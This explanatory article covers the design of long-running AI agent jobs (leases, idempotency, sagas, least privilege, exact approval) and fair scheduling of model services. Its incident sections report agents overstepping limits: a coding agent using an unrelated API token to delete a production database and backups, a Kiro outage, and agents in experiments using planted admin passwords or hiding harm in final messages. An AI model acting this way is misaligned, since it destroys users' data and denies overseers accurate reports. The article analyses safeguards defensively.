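# Running long AI agent jobs safely: job lifecycle, least privilege and exact approval

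## What happens to an agent's job from request to finish

A long-running AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal for hours, days or weeks, mostly without a person watching. The model produces only text, some of which requests actions such as reading a file or calling a payment service. A program around the model, called the *harness*, carries out these actions, returns the results to the model and keeps the records. The functions the harness can call for the model are called tools. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

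*Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) adds that long-running agents can recover from a failure and resume where they left off. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) gives examples from scientific computing, such as converting old Fortran software to a modern language, that could take days or weeks with a person checking in occasionally. Servers restart and connections drop over that time, so the work needs to exist independently of the program carrying it out. A *job* is a unit of agent work with a stated goal, an owner, limits and a recorded state, and it may outlive any one process (a single running copy of a program).

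An agent's job is much like the background jobs companies have run for decades, such as a nightly billing script. But a programmer fixes the script's steps in advance, so an engineer can read it and mark the points where a restart is safe. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) points out that an agent works out some of its steps while it runs. Its outputs also vary. The same model with the same goal may call different tools on a second run, or word the same request differently, so replaying a job from the beginning is a poor way to get back to where it stopped.

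The agent also acts on borrowed authority. A payment service receives the same company credentials whether a clerk or a model wrote the request. Sharma and Shah's earlier *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) therefore recommends treating the model's output as a proposal and letting ordinary software, which always gives the same verdict on the same input, decide whether to act on it. People remain responsible for what the agent does. Willison rejects the idea of agents as replacement staff because only a person can be held accountable for an action, which is a good reason to give every job a named owner.

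### The invoice job and its states

Suppose an agent has a job, called the invoice job here, to charge a customer 180 euros, record the payment in the company's database and email a receipt. Each of these is an *effect*, a change the job makes outside itself.

Someone in accounts submits an invoice job. *Admission* is the decision whether to start a submitted job, or its next step, immediately, make it wait, or refuse it. The system might refuse the invoice job because the sender isn't allowed to create billing work. If the payment service is busy, the job goes into a queue.

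When the job's turn comes, a worker (a process that runs jobs) takes a *lease* on it, a claim that expires at a set time unless the worker renews it. If the worker crashes, the lease expires and another worker can take the job. Sometimes the first worker was only slow, and it continues as if it still held the job. Each new lease therefore carries a higher number, the *fencing token*, so the company's database can reject a payment record that arrives with an older token.

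Once the job is running, the model finds the invoice and sends the harness a request to charge 180 euros. If company policy requires a person's consent for charges above 100 euros, the job waits for approval, possibly overnight. Then the harness sends the charge, and if it gets no response, it may try again. Repeating an operation is harmless if the operation is *idempotent*, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but charging a card is not. The harness therefore sends the charge request with an *idempotency key*, an identifier such as "invoice-2291-charge". A payment service that supports these keys carries out repeated requests with the same key only once.

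Suppose the charge succeeds, but the database rejects the payment record because a colleague cancelled the invoice that morning. The job then starts *compensating*, which means taking a later action to make up for an earlier effect without erasing it. After a refund, the customer has the 180 euros back, but the bank statement shows both the charge and the refund. The job ends as done or failed, or the system hands it to a person, for instance because the refund failed too.

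Published protocols divide this path up differently. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which models call tools, lets a slow tool call run as a "task". Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* lists five statuses: working, input required, completed, failed and cancelled. Tasks began as an experimental feature in November 2025 and became an official extension with the revision of 28 July 2026 (Vaswani, 2026, *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), through which one agent delegates work to another, has nine states, four of them final. Any further message to a task in a final state returns an error (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a discussion draft by Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), has the longest list, with fourteen task states that include queued, awaiting approval, retrying and rejected.

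None of the three has a state for compensation. An invoice job that was refunding a customer would probably show as "working", so an operator would have to look further to learn that anything had gone wrong.

The labels can also mislead. An MCP task covers one tool call, so the invoice job might contain several tasks, and a task can be "completed" even when its call returned an error. This happens, for example, if the card company declines the charge and the tool reports this as an ordinary error result. The server must acknowledge a request to cancel but doesn't have to stop the work, so if the owner cancels the invoice job just after the charge request goes out, the customer may still be charged.

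### What the system must store

Any process may stop between one state and the next, so the system has to record each state change in storage that outlasts the process. The invoice job needs at least the following records, roughly.

| New state | What goes into the record |
| --- | --- |
| Submitted | Job identifier, goal, owner, sender, limits on money and time |
| Admitted or refused | The decision and the reason for it |
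| Queued | Time of arrival, priority, what the job is waiting for |
| Leased | Which worker holds the job, when the lease lapses, the fencing token |
| Running | Before each effect: the exact request and its idempotency key. Afterwards: the reply or receipt |
| Waiting for approval | The exact action, who may approve it, when the request expires; later, the answer and who gave it |
| Retrying | The error, the number of attempts, the same key as before |
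| Compensating | The effect to make up for, the compensating action, and that action's own key and receipt |
| Done | Receipts for the charge, the payment record and the email |
| Failed | The last error and every effect that still stands |
| Handed to a person | The open question, the evidence so far, the person's name |

The order in which records are written also matters. An MCP server must not give the caller a task identifier until it has stored the task durably and a lookup of that identifier would succeed. Otherwise, the accounts department could hold a reference number for a job that was lost in a crash. The specification also advises the caller to store the identifier so that it can resume checking on the task after a crash of its own. For the same reason, the harness records the charge request and its key before sending them. A worker that takes over the job then knows that a charge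 may already have been sent and which key to reuse.

A job is most likely to outlast the process running it while it waits for a person. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes an agent system that builds recommendation models and keeps one database object for each request. The object holds the request's stage, the identifiers of outside computing jobs it has already started, the settings people have approved, and a field for the human decision. A restarted process can then repeat a step from the stored state without corrupting that state, but a repeated step that charges a card would still need an idempotency key to prevent a second charge.

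This record is also separate from the model's memory of its conversation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in agents, classifies the list of open commitments as live control state. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps its event log outside the harness, so a new harness can read the log and continue from the last entry.

An agent that has crashed cannot report its own crash, so in the design of Gosmar and colleagues a server infers it from missing heartbeats, the short signals an agent sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. The server records every change of state, and the source of each report, in a history that can only be added to. Heartbeats establish only that a worker reported recently, according to *AZOWL AgentOps* (Hong, 2026), which describes a system for governing deployed agents. To know that the customer paid,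 the operator needs the payment service's receipt.

### May it run, may it do this, and did someone agree?

People say that a job is "allowed" to do something and may mean any of three things.

The admission check determines whether a job may run now, based on the queue, the budget and the load on outside services. It does not determine whether the charge is correct or whether the job should be charging anyone.

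A job's permissions determine what kinds of action it may take. Logging in to the payment service proves only who is calling, not what the caller may do there. *Least privilege* means giving a job only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The invoice job has to charge one customer, write one payment record and send one email, so it doesn't need permission to delete customers. Refunds are a harder case because the job needs one only if something goes wrong. A designer has to choose between granting the permission from the start and leaving refunds to another component or a person.

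*Exact approval* is someone's consent to one fully specified action, and it is void if any part of the action changes. A manager who approves charging a customer 180 euros for invoice 2291 has not approved charging 190 euros, or charging another customer the same amount.

Answering yes to one question doesn't settle the others. The invoice job may have a worker and valid permission to charge cards before the manager has looked at the request. Or the manager may approve at once, but the payment service is down until the next morning. If somebody has corrected the amount by then, the approval no longer matches the charge.

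Hong's system, AZOWL, similarly has separate checks for the sender's right to submit work, the worker's lease and the protected action itself. In a laboratory test, Hong changed a report's delivery address after a person had approved the delivery. Neither AZOWL nor a comparison application built on the agent framework LangGraph sent anything. The comparison application halted when it found the mismatch, while AZOWL asked the approver again under the same job. The evidence is thin because Hong ran each condition only once, used stand-in services and did not test whether the job could finish after a second approval. The test does show that the check can run in ordinary code, outside the model.

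### When the reply never comes

The harness sends the charge, waits thirty seconds and gets no reply. The request may have been lost on the way, in which case the customer has paid nothing. The payment service may have charged the card, but its reply was lost. Or the request may still be queued at the payment service, and the charge will go through in another minute. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, points out that the harness gets the same timeout in all of these cases, so no rule based on the timeout alone can correctly decide whether to retry.

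Checking the list of recent charges reveals the first charge only if it has already gone through and the list is up to date. If the first request is still in the queue, the list shows no charge, the harness sends a second request, and then the first one takes effect. This is a *late commit*, a request that takes effect after the caller has given up on it ("commit" is the usual word for making a change permanent). Li proves that checking alone cannot rule out a double charge unless somebody knows how long a request can stay in transit. An idempotency key can rule it out, provided that the second request carries the same key as the first. If the model invents a new key for the retry, the payment service cannot recognise the two requests as one.

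Sometimes the receiving system itself prevents a repeated action. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of tests of how well agents recover from failures, found that blind retries after a lost reply duplicated effects unless something downstream stopped them. In one task, a database that required each entry to be unique blocked the repeat.

Databases handle half-finished work with transactions. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does, and the database can discard them all until it commits. But a transaction can't cover the whole invoice job, because the database can't undo a charge made by the payment service. Suppose the harness opens a transaction, writes the payment record, calls the payment service and then commits. If the commit fails after the charge has gone through, the database removes the payment record, but the customer has still been charged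 180 euros. If the harness instead commits the record before making the charge, a crash in between leaves a record of a payment that was never made.

No order of steps closes the gap, because the payment company keeps its own records and the invoice job's database cannot roll them back. Separate databases can commit together using two-phase commit, in which each one holds its change open until a coordinator tells it to commit. Public payment and email services rarely offer this to their customers, and an email cannot be held open once it has been sent.

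*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) describes a company-run ledger that stores a verdict on each proposed effect. If a worker loses its connection and queries the ledger again about the same effect, the ledger returns the earlier verdict without dispatching the effect a second time. The design does not guarantee that outside services are idempotent, so the component that talks to the payment service must either provide idempotency or determine afterwards what happened.

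For work that crosses these boundaries, the usual substitute for a transaction is a *saga*, which splits a long piece of work into steps that commit separately and each have a compensating action. In the invoice job, a refund compensates for the charge, a correcting entry offsets the payment record, and a second email corrects the receipt. The refund is itself a request to the payment service, so its reply can also get lost.

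## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental businesses. The data could be recovered only if someone had kept another copy, and the company spent a weekend not knowing whether anyone had.

### From a staging task to a deleted volume

PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch (login details that did not match). It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, roughly the cloud equivalent of a hard disk, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. To do so, it looked for an API token, a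 long password that a program uses to identify itself to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

The agent used that token to send Railway a single volumeDelete request. The volume held both the production database, which the rental companies' live bookings depended on, and its backups. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives that date, and Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon". Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

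Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. In the meantime, PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Stripe, the payment company, kept billing some newer customers who were no longer in PocketOS's database.

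Crane and Railway published the same request, and Railway confirmed that the token was genuine and was on the user's machine. The evidence for why the agent sent the request is much weaker, because it comes from an explanation the agent wrote when Crane asked for one. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation.

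Crane calls this a confession, but a model can write a fluent account of its motives whether or not it is accurate. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents in simulated environments and ran current models in them. In 77 of the 136 sessions where Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm. An agent that admits everything is a different case, but its admission is no substitute for a log of its tool calls, and Crane's post does not include one.

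A log would also show the order of events, on which accounts differ. Crane says the agent decided to delete the volume and then looked for a token. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) says the agent found the token while searching the code for a way to continue, and then used it. The rule the agent admitted breaking is also narrower than the headlines suggested. It forbids destructive commands in git, the program developers use to keep versions of their code, so it doesn't cover a request to a cloud provider.

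### What the token could do

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. Railway accepted it for any operation in the account, including deleting production volumes. Crane writes that the page for creating tokens did not warn of this, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side and lists four levels of access.

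| Level | What it reaches | Could it have deleted PocketOS's production volume? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account token | Everything in the account, across all workspaces | Yes; the agent found one of these |
| Workspace token | Everything in one team's workspace | Yes, if issued for the workspace with the volume |
| Project token | One environment, such as staging, in one project | Only if issued for production |
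| OAuth | Whatever a user grants to an outside application | Depends on the grant |

Crane complains that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by environment, resource or operation. The claim about environments is wrong, since Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens, each tied to one environment, in August 2025. Abdelwahab concedes that the page made it hard to see which level to pick and that the easiest route led to the broadest token.

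Crane seems to be right about operations. In September 2026 a customer, 0xsikipon, reported in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that project tokens can create and delete volumes but not rename them. The domains that rental companies use presumably belong to production, so a project token for managing them would have been a production token and could have deleted the same volume. Crane needed a token that could only change domains, and none of the three ordinary kinds would have provided that.

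In practice, a job therefore has the permissions of every credential it can read. If someone has left an administrator's token on the machine where the invoice job runs, the job can do whatever the administrator can, no matter how carefully its owner limited the job's own login.

Experiments suggest that some models do pick up such credentials. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents narrow database permissions and planted an administrator's password in a table. The agents used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. Qwen3.5-9B saw the password in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. These were small models, and the pattern emerged only in a later analysis. In the task designed to test for this behavior, no agent found the password, but agents tried to guess their way into an administrator's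 account in 127 of 288 trials.

### Why the deletion was immediate, and how the data came back

If Crane had deleted the volume by hand in Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems, Railway would have waited 48 hours before erasing it and offered an undo button. The API erased the volume at once. Abdelwahab calls the API route the agent used "legacy" and explains that deployment scripts had always relied on the API to carry out any request with a valid token. That made some sense for fixed scripts, but no person had considered this deletion before Railway received the request.

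Railway's documentation had warned, in a list of caveats, that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". In Abdelwahab's milder description, deleting the volume also deleted the backup entries attached to it, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" of all customers' data at another site. Kaya and colleagues say Railway recovered the data from its own backups, though Abdelwahab does not specify which copy it used.

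Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as apparently complete. Early articles reporting that PocketOS permanently lost three months of bookings are therefore out of date. The outage was still serious because nobody could confirm the backup for 30 hours, and rental desks needed the bookings on Saturday morning.

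According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, volume deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. Railway also delays deleting the backups and has promised to make token levels clearer. Crane had asked for more, including tokens limited by operation, published recovery times and a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. Crane holds Railway more responsible than Cursor. Many users on X partly blamed PocketOS, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

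### The Kiro outage at Amazon

Crane and Railway agree on most of the facts, but in an earlier case at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the parties dispute even whether AI was the cause. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that in mid-December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, said there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

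Amazon published a rebuttal that attributed the event to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions under which someone works), and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon called the claim of a second event "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization by default before taking any action, and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

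Both accounts of the December event can be true. The broad role explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, and the newspaper's sources describe how the deletion happened. It remains unclear what happened to the request for authorization. An engineer may have switched it off, or may have seen it and agreed. These possibilities call for different fixes, and Amazon did not say which applied. Amazon has since required peer review for production access, but The Stack pointed out that it did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents.

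Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the deletion. In 30 repeated sessions with GPT-5.6-luna, the agent never deleted the environment, which puts the true rate in their version at no more than about 11 per cent. Older and weaker models did not delete it either. The public reports describe the harmful action but almost nothing of the session before it, so the researchers had to guess what Kiro had seen, and their results therefore do not vindicate Amazon.

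### Which single safeguard would have been enough

PocketOS already had written instructions, but they did not prevent the deletion. Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives, are "advisory, not enforcing". Experiments by Wang and colleagues support this. On the replications that models failed most often, they caused harm in 85 to 98 per cent of sessions, and repeating the relevant rule in the user's message reduced this only to 67 to 80 per cent.

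If the token had worked only for domains, Railway would have refused the PocketOS deletion request. The 48-hour delay would have let the request through, but Crane noticed within minutes and could have undone the deletion. If PocketOS could have had only one of these safeguards, the delay looks like the better choice because it works whichever token an agent finds, although it depends on someone noticing in time.

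If other safeguards fail, backups that the agent cannot reach are the fallback. Kaya and colleagues used scripts to reproduce 22 typical mistakes on four database systems, and the vendors' minimum backup setup restored all the protected data that was lost. They also compared PocketOS with two other cases. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a company's production database, and in February 2026 a coding agent did the same at DataTalks.Club. In all three cases, instructions failed to prevent the deletion, but the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach.

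An undo window would have helped Amazon less, because the reported harm was an interruption, not lost data. A narrower role would have prevented the outage if Kiro could have done its task without permission to delete environments, but neither account establishes whether it could. The surer safeguard is a person who sees the proposed deletion and knows that customers depend on the environment. When Wang and colleagues added a simulated user who approved only what the task had asked for, none of the five models caused harm in any of 135 sessions, though a real engineer in a hurry may approve more.

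### How often this happens

One incident shows that this chain of events can happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many agents encountered a similar mismatch that week and stopped to ask.

Collections of incidents don't solve this. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 public disclosures in *The Agent Incident Registry*. Among the 336 in which a generative AI agent acted, 24 per cent involved real harm, but leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the figure to 40 per cent. The researchers warn against reading either figure as a failure rate. Wang and colleagues counted 63 eligible incidents in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026, but the increase could come from more failures, more agents in use or more reporting.

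The catalog shows that the PocketOS deletion is typical of the harm people report. Of the 72 incidents that harmed someone outside a test, 62 had no attacker, and data loss was the most common result.

Even within one company, the number of incidents attributed to AI depends on who assigns the cause. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI had not caused it.

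Estimating how often agents cause such damage requires records of ordinary sessions as well as disasters. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 real coding sessions. In one, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent's changes destroyed the existing user accounts and later risked destroying them again. For a case like PocketOS, the useful denominator would be the number of sessions in which an agent could read a token able to delete production data. The choice of denominator can change the rate greatly. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, agents used the planted password in 0.6 per cent of all trials, but Qwen3.5-9B used it in 29 per cent of the trials in which it saw the password.

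## Deciding which jobs run: HiveMind and fair scheduling

When a company runs many agents at once, some fail because they all need the same model service at the same moment. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a failure. On 15 April 2026, the researchers started eleven coding agents that shared one Anthropic account. Three failed, two from dropped connections and one from a server error. Each of the three had used about 45,000 tokens and lost all its work. (Tokens here are the short pieces of text in which services measure and bill a model's work, not access tokens like the one in the PocketOS case.) The researchers think that starting the agents five seconds apart would have saved all eleven, but they don't report testing this.

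### A gate in front of the model service

HiveMind is a proxy that receives agents' requests and forwards them to the model service. The only change agents need is the address they call.

HiveMind limits how many requests can be in progress at once. When the limit is reached, it holds new requests until another one finishes. The default limit for Anthropic's service is five. HiveMind halves the limit when replies slow down or errors come back, then raises it by half a request at a time once replies are quick. If half of the last twenty requests have failed, HiveMind stops forwarding requests for ten seconds, then sends a single one to check whether the service has recovered.

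The queue puts higher-priority tasks first, breaking ties by lower estimated token use and then by earlier arrival. A task that depends on others waits until they finish. A long task could wait a very long time behind a stream of short ones, because its priority does not rise while it waits.

Each agent also has a token budget. HiveMind warns the agent at 85 per cent, and at 100 per cent it saves the agent's state and stops it. This protects the other agents from a runaway one. But HiveMind monitors only calls to the model, not what the agent's tools are doing, so it could stop the invoice job just after the job has made the charge and before it has recorded the payment. The budget for such a job needs a reserve of tokens for finishing the job or compensating for the steps already taken.

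Model services limit how many requests and tokens each account may use per minute, and many include the remaining allowance in each reply. HiveMind reads this allowance and pauses the agents when it runs low. It also keeps its own count for services that don't report one. If the service still refuses a request, HiveMind waits and retries without passing the error to the agent. The wait roughly doubles with each attempt and includes a random amount, unless the service specifies how long to wait. A retry may use extra tokens, but it cannot repeat an action such as charging a customer, because a model call by itself changes nothing outside the job.

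### What the HiveMind experiments found

Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind against a simulated model service. Each simulated agent made a series of calls and stopped running at the first error it could not recover from.

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Injected errors | Agents lost without HiveMind | Agents lost with HiveMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 50 | none | 0% | 0% |
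| 10 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | none | 100% | 0% |
| 11 (modelled on the April failure) | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| 10, with sudden delays | 60 | none | 100% | 0% |

The left-hand failure rates look so high partly because the agents running without HiveMind seem to have had no retries of their own, so a single refusal was enough to kill one. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying separately would all retry at once and hit the limit again. That is plausible, but they report no run with agents that retry. They attribute the remaining losses in two scenarios to injected errors, but this cannot explain the 10 per cent lost in two others, which had no injected errors.

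The researchers then switched off parts of HiveMind in the eleven-agent scenario. Seven agents died without retries, and nine died with only the admission gate, which the researchers had expected to be enough. None died when they removed only the gate or only the tracking of rate limits. The complete system also lost none, although it had lost two in the same scenario in the main experiment. A difference of one or two agents is therefore probably chance, and only retries have a clear benefit.

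HiveMind has not yet been tested on the kind of service it was built for. The tests with real models used two servers on a local machine, and all ten agents finished with or without HiveMind because those servers queue requests themselves. The tests did show that the proxy adds less than three milliseconds per request.

### CONCUR: limiting agents instead of requests

HiveMind's gate ignores an agent that is between requests, but a company that runs a model on its own hardware has to account for that agent because it still takes up memory. The server stores its intermediate results for all the text an agent has accumulated in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process that text again at the next call. When memory runs short, the server discards the least recently used results. Those often belong to an agent waiting for a tool, and when the tool finishes, the server has to redo the work,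 which pushes out another agent's results.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *CONCUR* that this recomputation took 49 per cent of the total time in one large run. To reduce it, CONCUR limits the number of active agents. It adds two agents while less than 20 per cent of the cache is in use. It halves the number when more than 50 per cent is in use and the server finds less than 20 per cent of what it looks for in the cache. Otherwise it leaves the number unchanged. Senders using TCP, the internet protocol, adjust their rate in much the same way, raising it gradually and cutting it sharply when data goes missing.

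With a batch of 256 on eight graphics processors (GPUs), Qwen3-32B took 1,480 seconds without any control and 362 seconds with CONCUR, which made it 4.09 times as fast. A fixed cap on requests slowed the same batch to 2,049 seconds because it delayed long-running agents until the server had discarded their results. With CONCUR, the larger DeepSeek-V3 ran 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast. CONCUR also beat every fixed cap tested on the number of agents.

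However, lowering the first threshold from 20 to 10 per cent lengthened the 362-second run to 2,894 seconds, about twice as long as with no control. An operator would have to tune the thresholds for each installation.

### Max-min fairness and the Virtual Token Counter

HiveMind and CONCUR prevent a service from being overloaded, but neither has a rule for sharing it between users. The usual starting point is *max-min fairness*. A division is max-min fair if no user's share can grow without shrinking the share of a user who has the same amount or less. A scheduler can find this division by raising everyone's share at the same rate and stopping each share when its user has all they want. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a conference talk by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gives the example of three users sharing a processor, one of whom wants only 20 per cent of it. That user gets 20 per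 cent and the others get 40 per cent each. Everyone can have at least an equal share, and nobody gains by asking for more than they need. If some users matter more, weights can replace the equal shares.

Applying this to language models is harder because an answer's length is unknown until the model has written it. Many services used to process requests in order of arrival, which lets one busy client delay everyone, or limit each client's requests per minute, which wastes capacity when the service is quiet. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to define fairness between clients by measuring the service each receives in tokens. Its algorithm, the Virtual Token Counter, works as follows.

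1. Each client has a counter that starts at zero.
2. When the server has room, it takes the oldest waiting request from the client with the lowest counter and adds the request's input tokens to that counter. It repeats this until the next request does not fit in memory.
3. After each step of generation, the server adds the new output tokens to the counters of the clients receiving them. Output tokens weigh more than input tokens because they cost more to produce.
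4. When a client with nothing waiting sends a request, the server lifts that client's counter to at least the lowest counter among the clients already waiting. If nobody is waiting, it uses the counter of the client that last left the queue.

Without the last step, a client returning after a week without requests would have a very low counter, and the scheduler could serve it ahead of everyone else until its counter caught up.

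Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on how unequal the result can be. If two clients both have requests waiting throughout some period, the service they receive, in weighted tokens, differs by at most 2 × max(w_in × L, w_out × M), where L is the longest possible input, M is the number of tokens that fit in a running batch, and w_in and w_out are the weights for input and output tokens. With weights of 1 and 2 and a batch of 10,000 tokens, the gap stays within 40,000 weighted tokens however long the period lasts. They also prove that any scheduler that uses all available room and never interrupts a request will sometimes produce a gap of w_out × M, here 20,000, so no such scheduler could improve the guarantee by more than a factor of two.

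Giving clients equal numbers of tokens does not always give them equal service. *Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared clients with the same token total, some sending many short requests and others a few long ones, and found very different waiting times and hardware loads. It proposes counting waiting time and hardware use as well, which requires predicting both before a request runs.

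### Jobs that need more than tokens

A job may also need sandboxes (closed-off environments where an agent can run code) and some of a reviewer's time. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a rule for sharing several kinds of resources. A user's dominant resource is the one they hold the largest fraction of, and that fraction is their dominant share. Whenever there is room, the scheduler starts a job for the user with the smallest dominant share.

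Suppose a company has 18 sandboxes and nine hours of reviewers' time a day. Each of Ana's jobs needs four sandboxes and one hour of review, and each of Ben's needs one sandbox and three hours. The rule gives Ana three jobs, which take 12 of the 18 sandboxes, and Ben two jobs, which take six of the nine hours, so each has a dominant share of two thirds. (The numbers come from the talk, which uses processors and memory.) Equalising the sum of each user's fractions instead can give a user less than a separate system would. In another example from the talk, one user gets 43 per cent of both resources instead of half.

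The calculation assumes that every job needs its resources in a fixed proportion. Agent jobs fit this assumption poorly. The invoice job, for example, might need no reviewer on most days but an hour of a reviewer's time when a refund fails. Measuring what jobs use helps, but only afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a long review of research and practice, recommends the simpler precaution of setting a separate limit for each scarce resource, including reviewers' attention. Limits on plentiful resources do little. When Jarmak replayed eleven weeks of work under different scheduling policies, the choice made almost no difference except in one pool where jobs regularly exceeded capacity.

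### One agent against twenty

All these rules depend on who counts as a user. Suppose Ana and Ben are entitled to equal shares of a model service that handles one request at a time and takes three seconds for each. Ana runs one agent that needs 30 calls, one after another, so it would finish in 90 seconds if it had the service to itself. Ben runs one agent that has split its work among twenty subagents, each of which always has two requests waiting.

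| Rule | Ana's share of the service | Time for Ana's 30 calls | The same if Ben has forty subagents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First come, first served | 1/41 | 62 minutes | 122 minutes |
| Equal share per request | 1/41 | 62 minutes | 122 minutes |
| Equal share per agent | 1/21 | 32 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Equal share per user | 1/2 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

The top two rows match only because all the requests are the same length. If Ben's requests took six seconds each, Ana would wait twice as long under first come, first served, but her wait would not increase under an equal share per request.

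Under every rule except the last, Ben can slow Ana down by starting more subagents. Fairness per user removes that incentive and delays Ben very little, because Ana finishes after three minutes and Ben then has the whole service. Fairness per agent makes sense if the twenty agents work for twenty different customers. The Virtual Token Counter can provide either kind of fairness, depending on whether the operator gives a counter to each person or to each agent. HiveMind sets token budgets per agent, so Ben would have twenty budgets.

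### Why equal tokens can leave an agent behind

*Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) measures fairness by how long an agent's whole job takes. An agent's slowdown is the time its model calls took, including waiting, divided by the time they would have taken with the service to itself. Ana's slowdown is 21 under equal shares per agent and 2 under equal shares per user. Two people sharing a service should expect a slowdown of 2, so the paper also calculates a normalised slowdown, which is the service a job was entitled to divided by the service it received. A value of 1 means a fair share. Ana scores 10.5 under the per-agent rule and 1 under the per-user rule.

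In this calculation, an agent and all the subagents it starts count as one job with one share. Adding subagents therefore doesn't increase Ben's share, but starting twenty separate agents would, because each would count as a separate job regardless of who owns it.

An agent can receive its fair share of tokens and still progress more slowly than others. It must wait for each response before sending its next request, so short delays add up over hundreds of calls. The time needed to generate a token also varies. In tests with Qwen and Llama models, each generation step took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long when the context of every request grew from about 4,000 to 123,000 tokens. Servers advance all the requests in a batch together, so agents with long histories slow down those with short ones.

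Measures that speed up the service as a whole can make this worse. When the server kept the cached results of paused agents in memory, the median normalised slowdown fell from 1.4 to 1.0, but the 99th percentile, which only the worst-affected one per cent of agents exceed, rose from 6.6 to 10.7. Most agents resumed quickly, but a few waited a long time to be admitted. CONCUR may have the same side effect, since it protects the agents it has already admitted. Chen and colleagues report the time for the whole batch rather than for each agent, so their results don't show whether it does.

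Lee and colleagues built Duru, a scheduler that updates each agent's normalised slowdown as it runs and serves the agent furthest behind first. If that agent's data does not fit in memory, Duru tries the next agent to avoid leaving capacity idle. Duru admits a waiting agent whose normalised slowdown has reached 1 even when memory is over its limit.

The researchers replayed recorded sessions of coding agents in 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware. In 14 of them, Duru cut the 99th percentile of normalised slowdown by between 14 and 80 per cent compared with an existing scheduler. Total throughput ranged from 92 to 127 per cent of that scheduler's. Scheduling became less fair in the remaining combination, Qwen on Nvidia's H100 with sessions from GitHub Copilot. The worst delays there occurred because the server processed long new inputs while generating answers for other agents,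 and changing the order of service does not prevent that.

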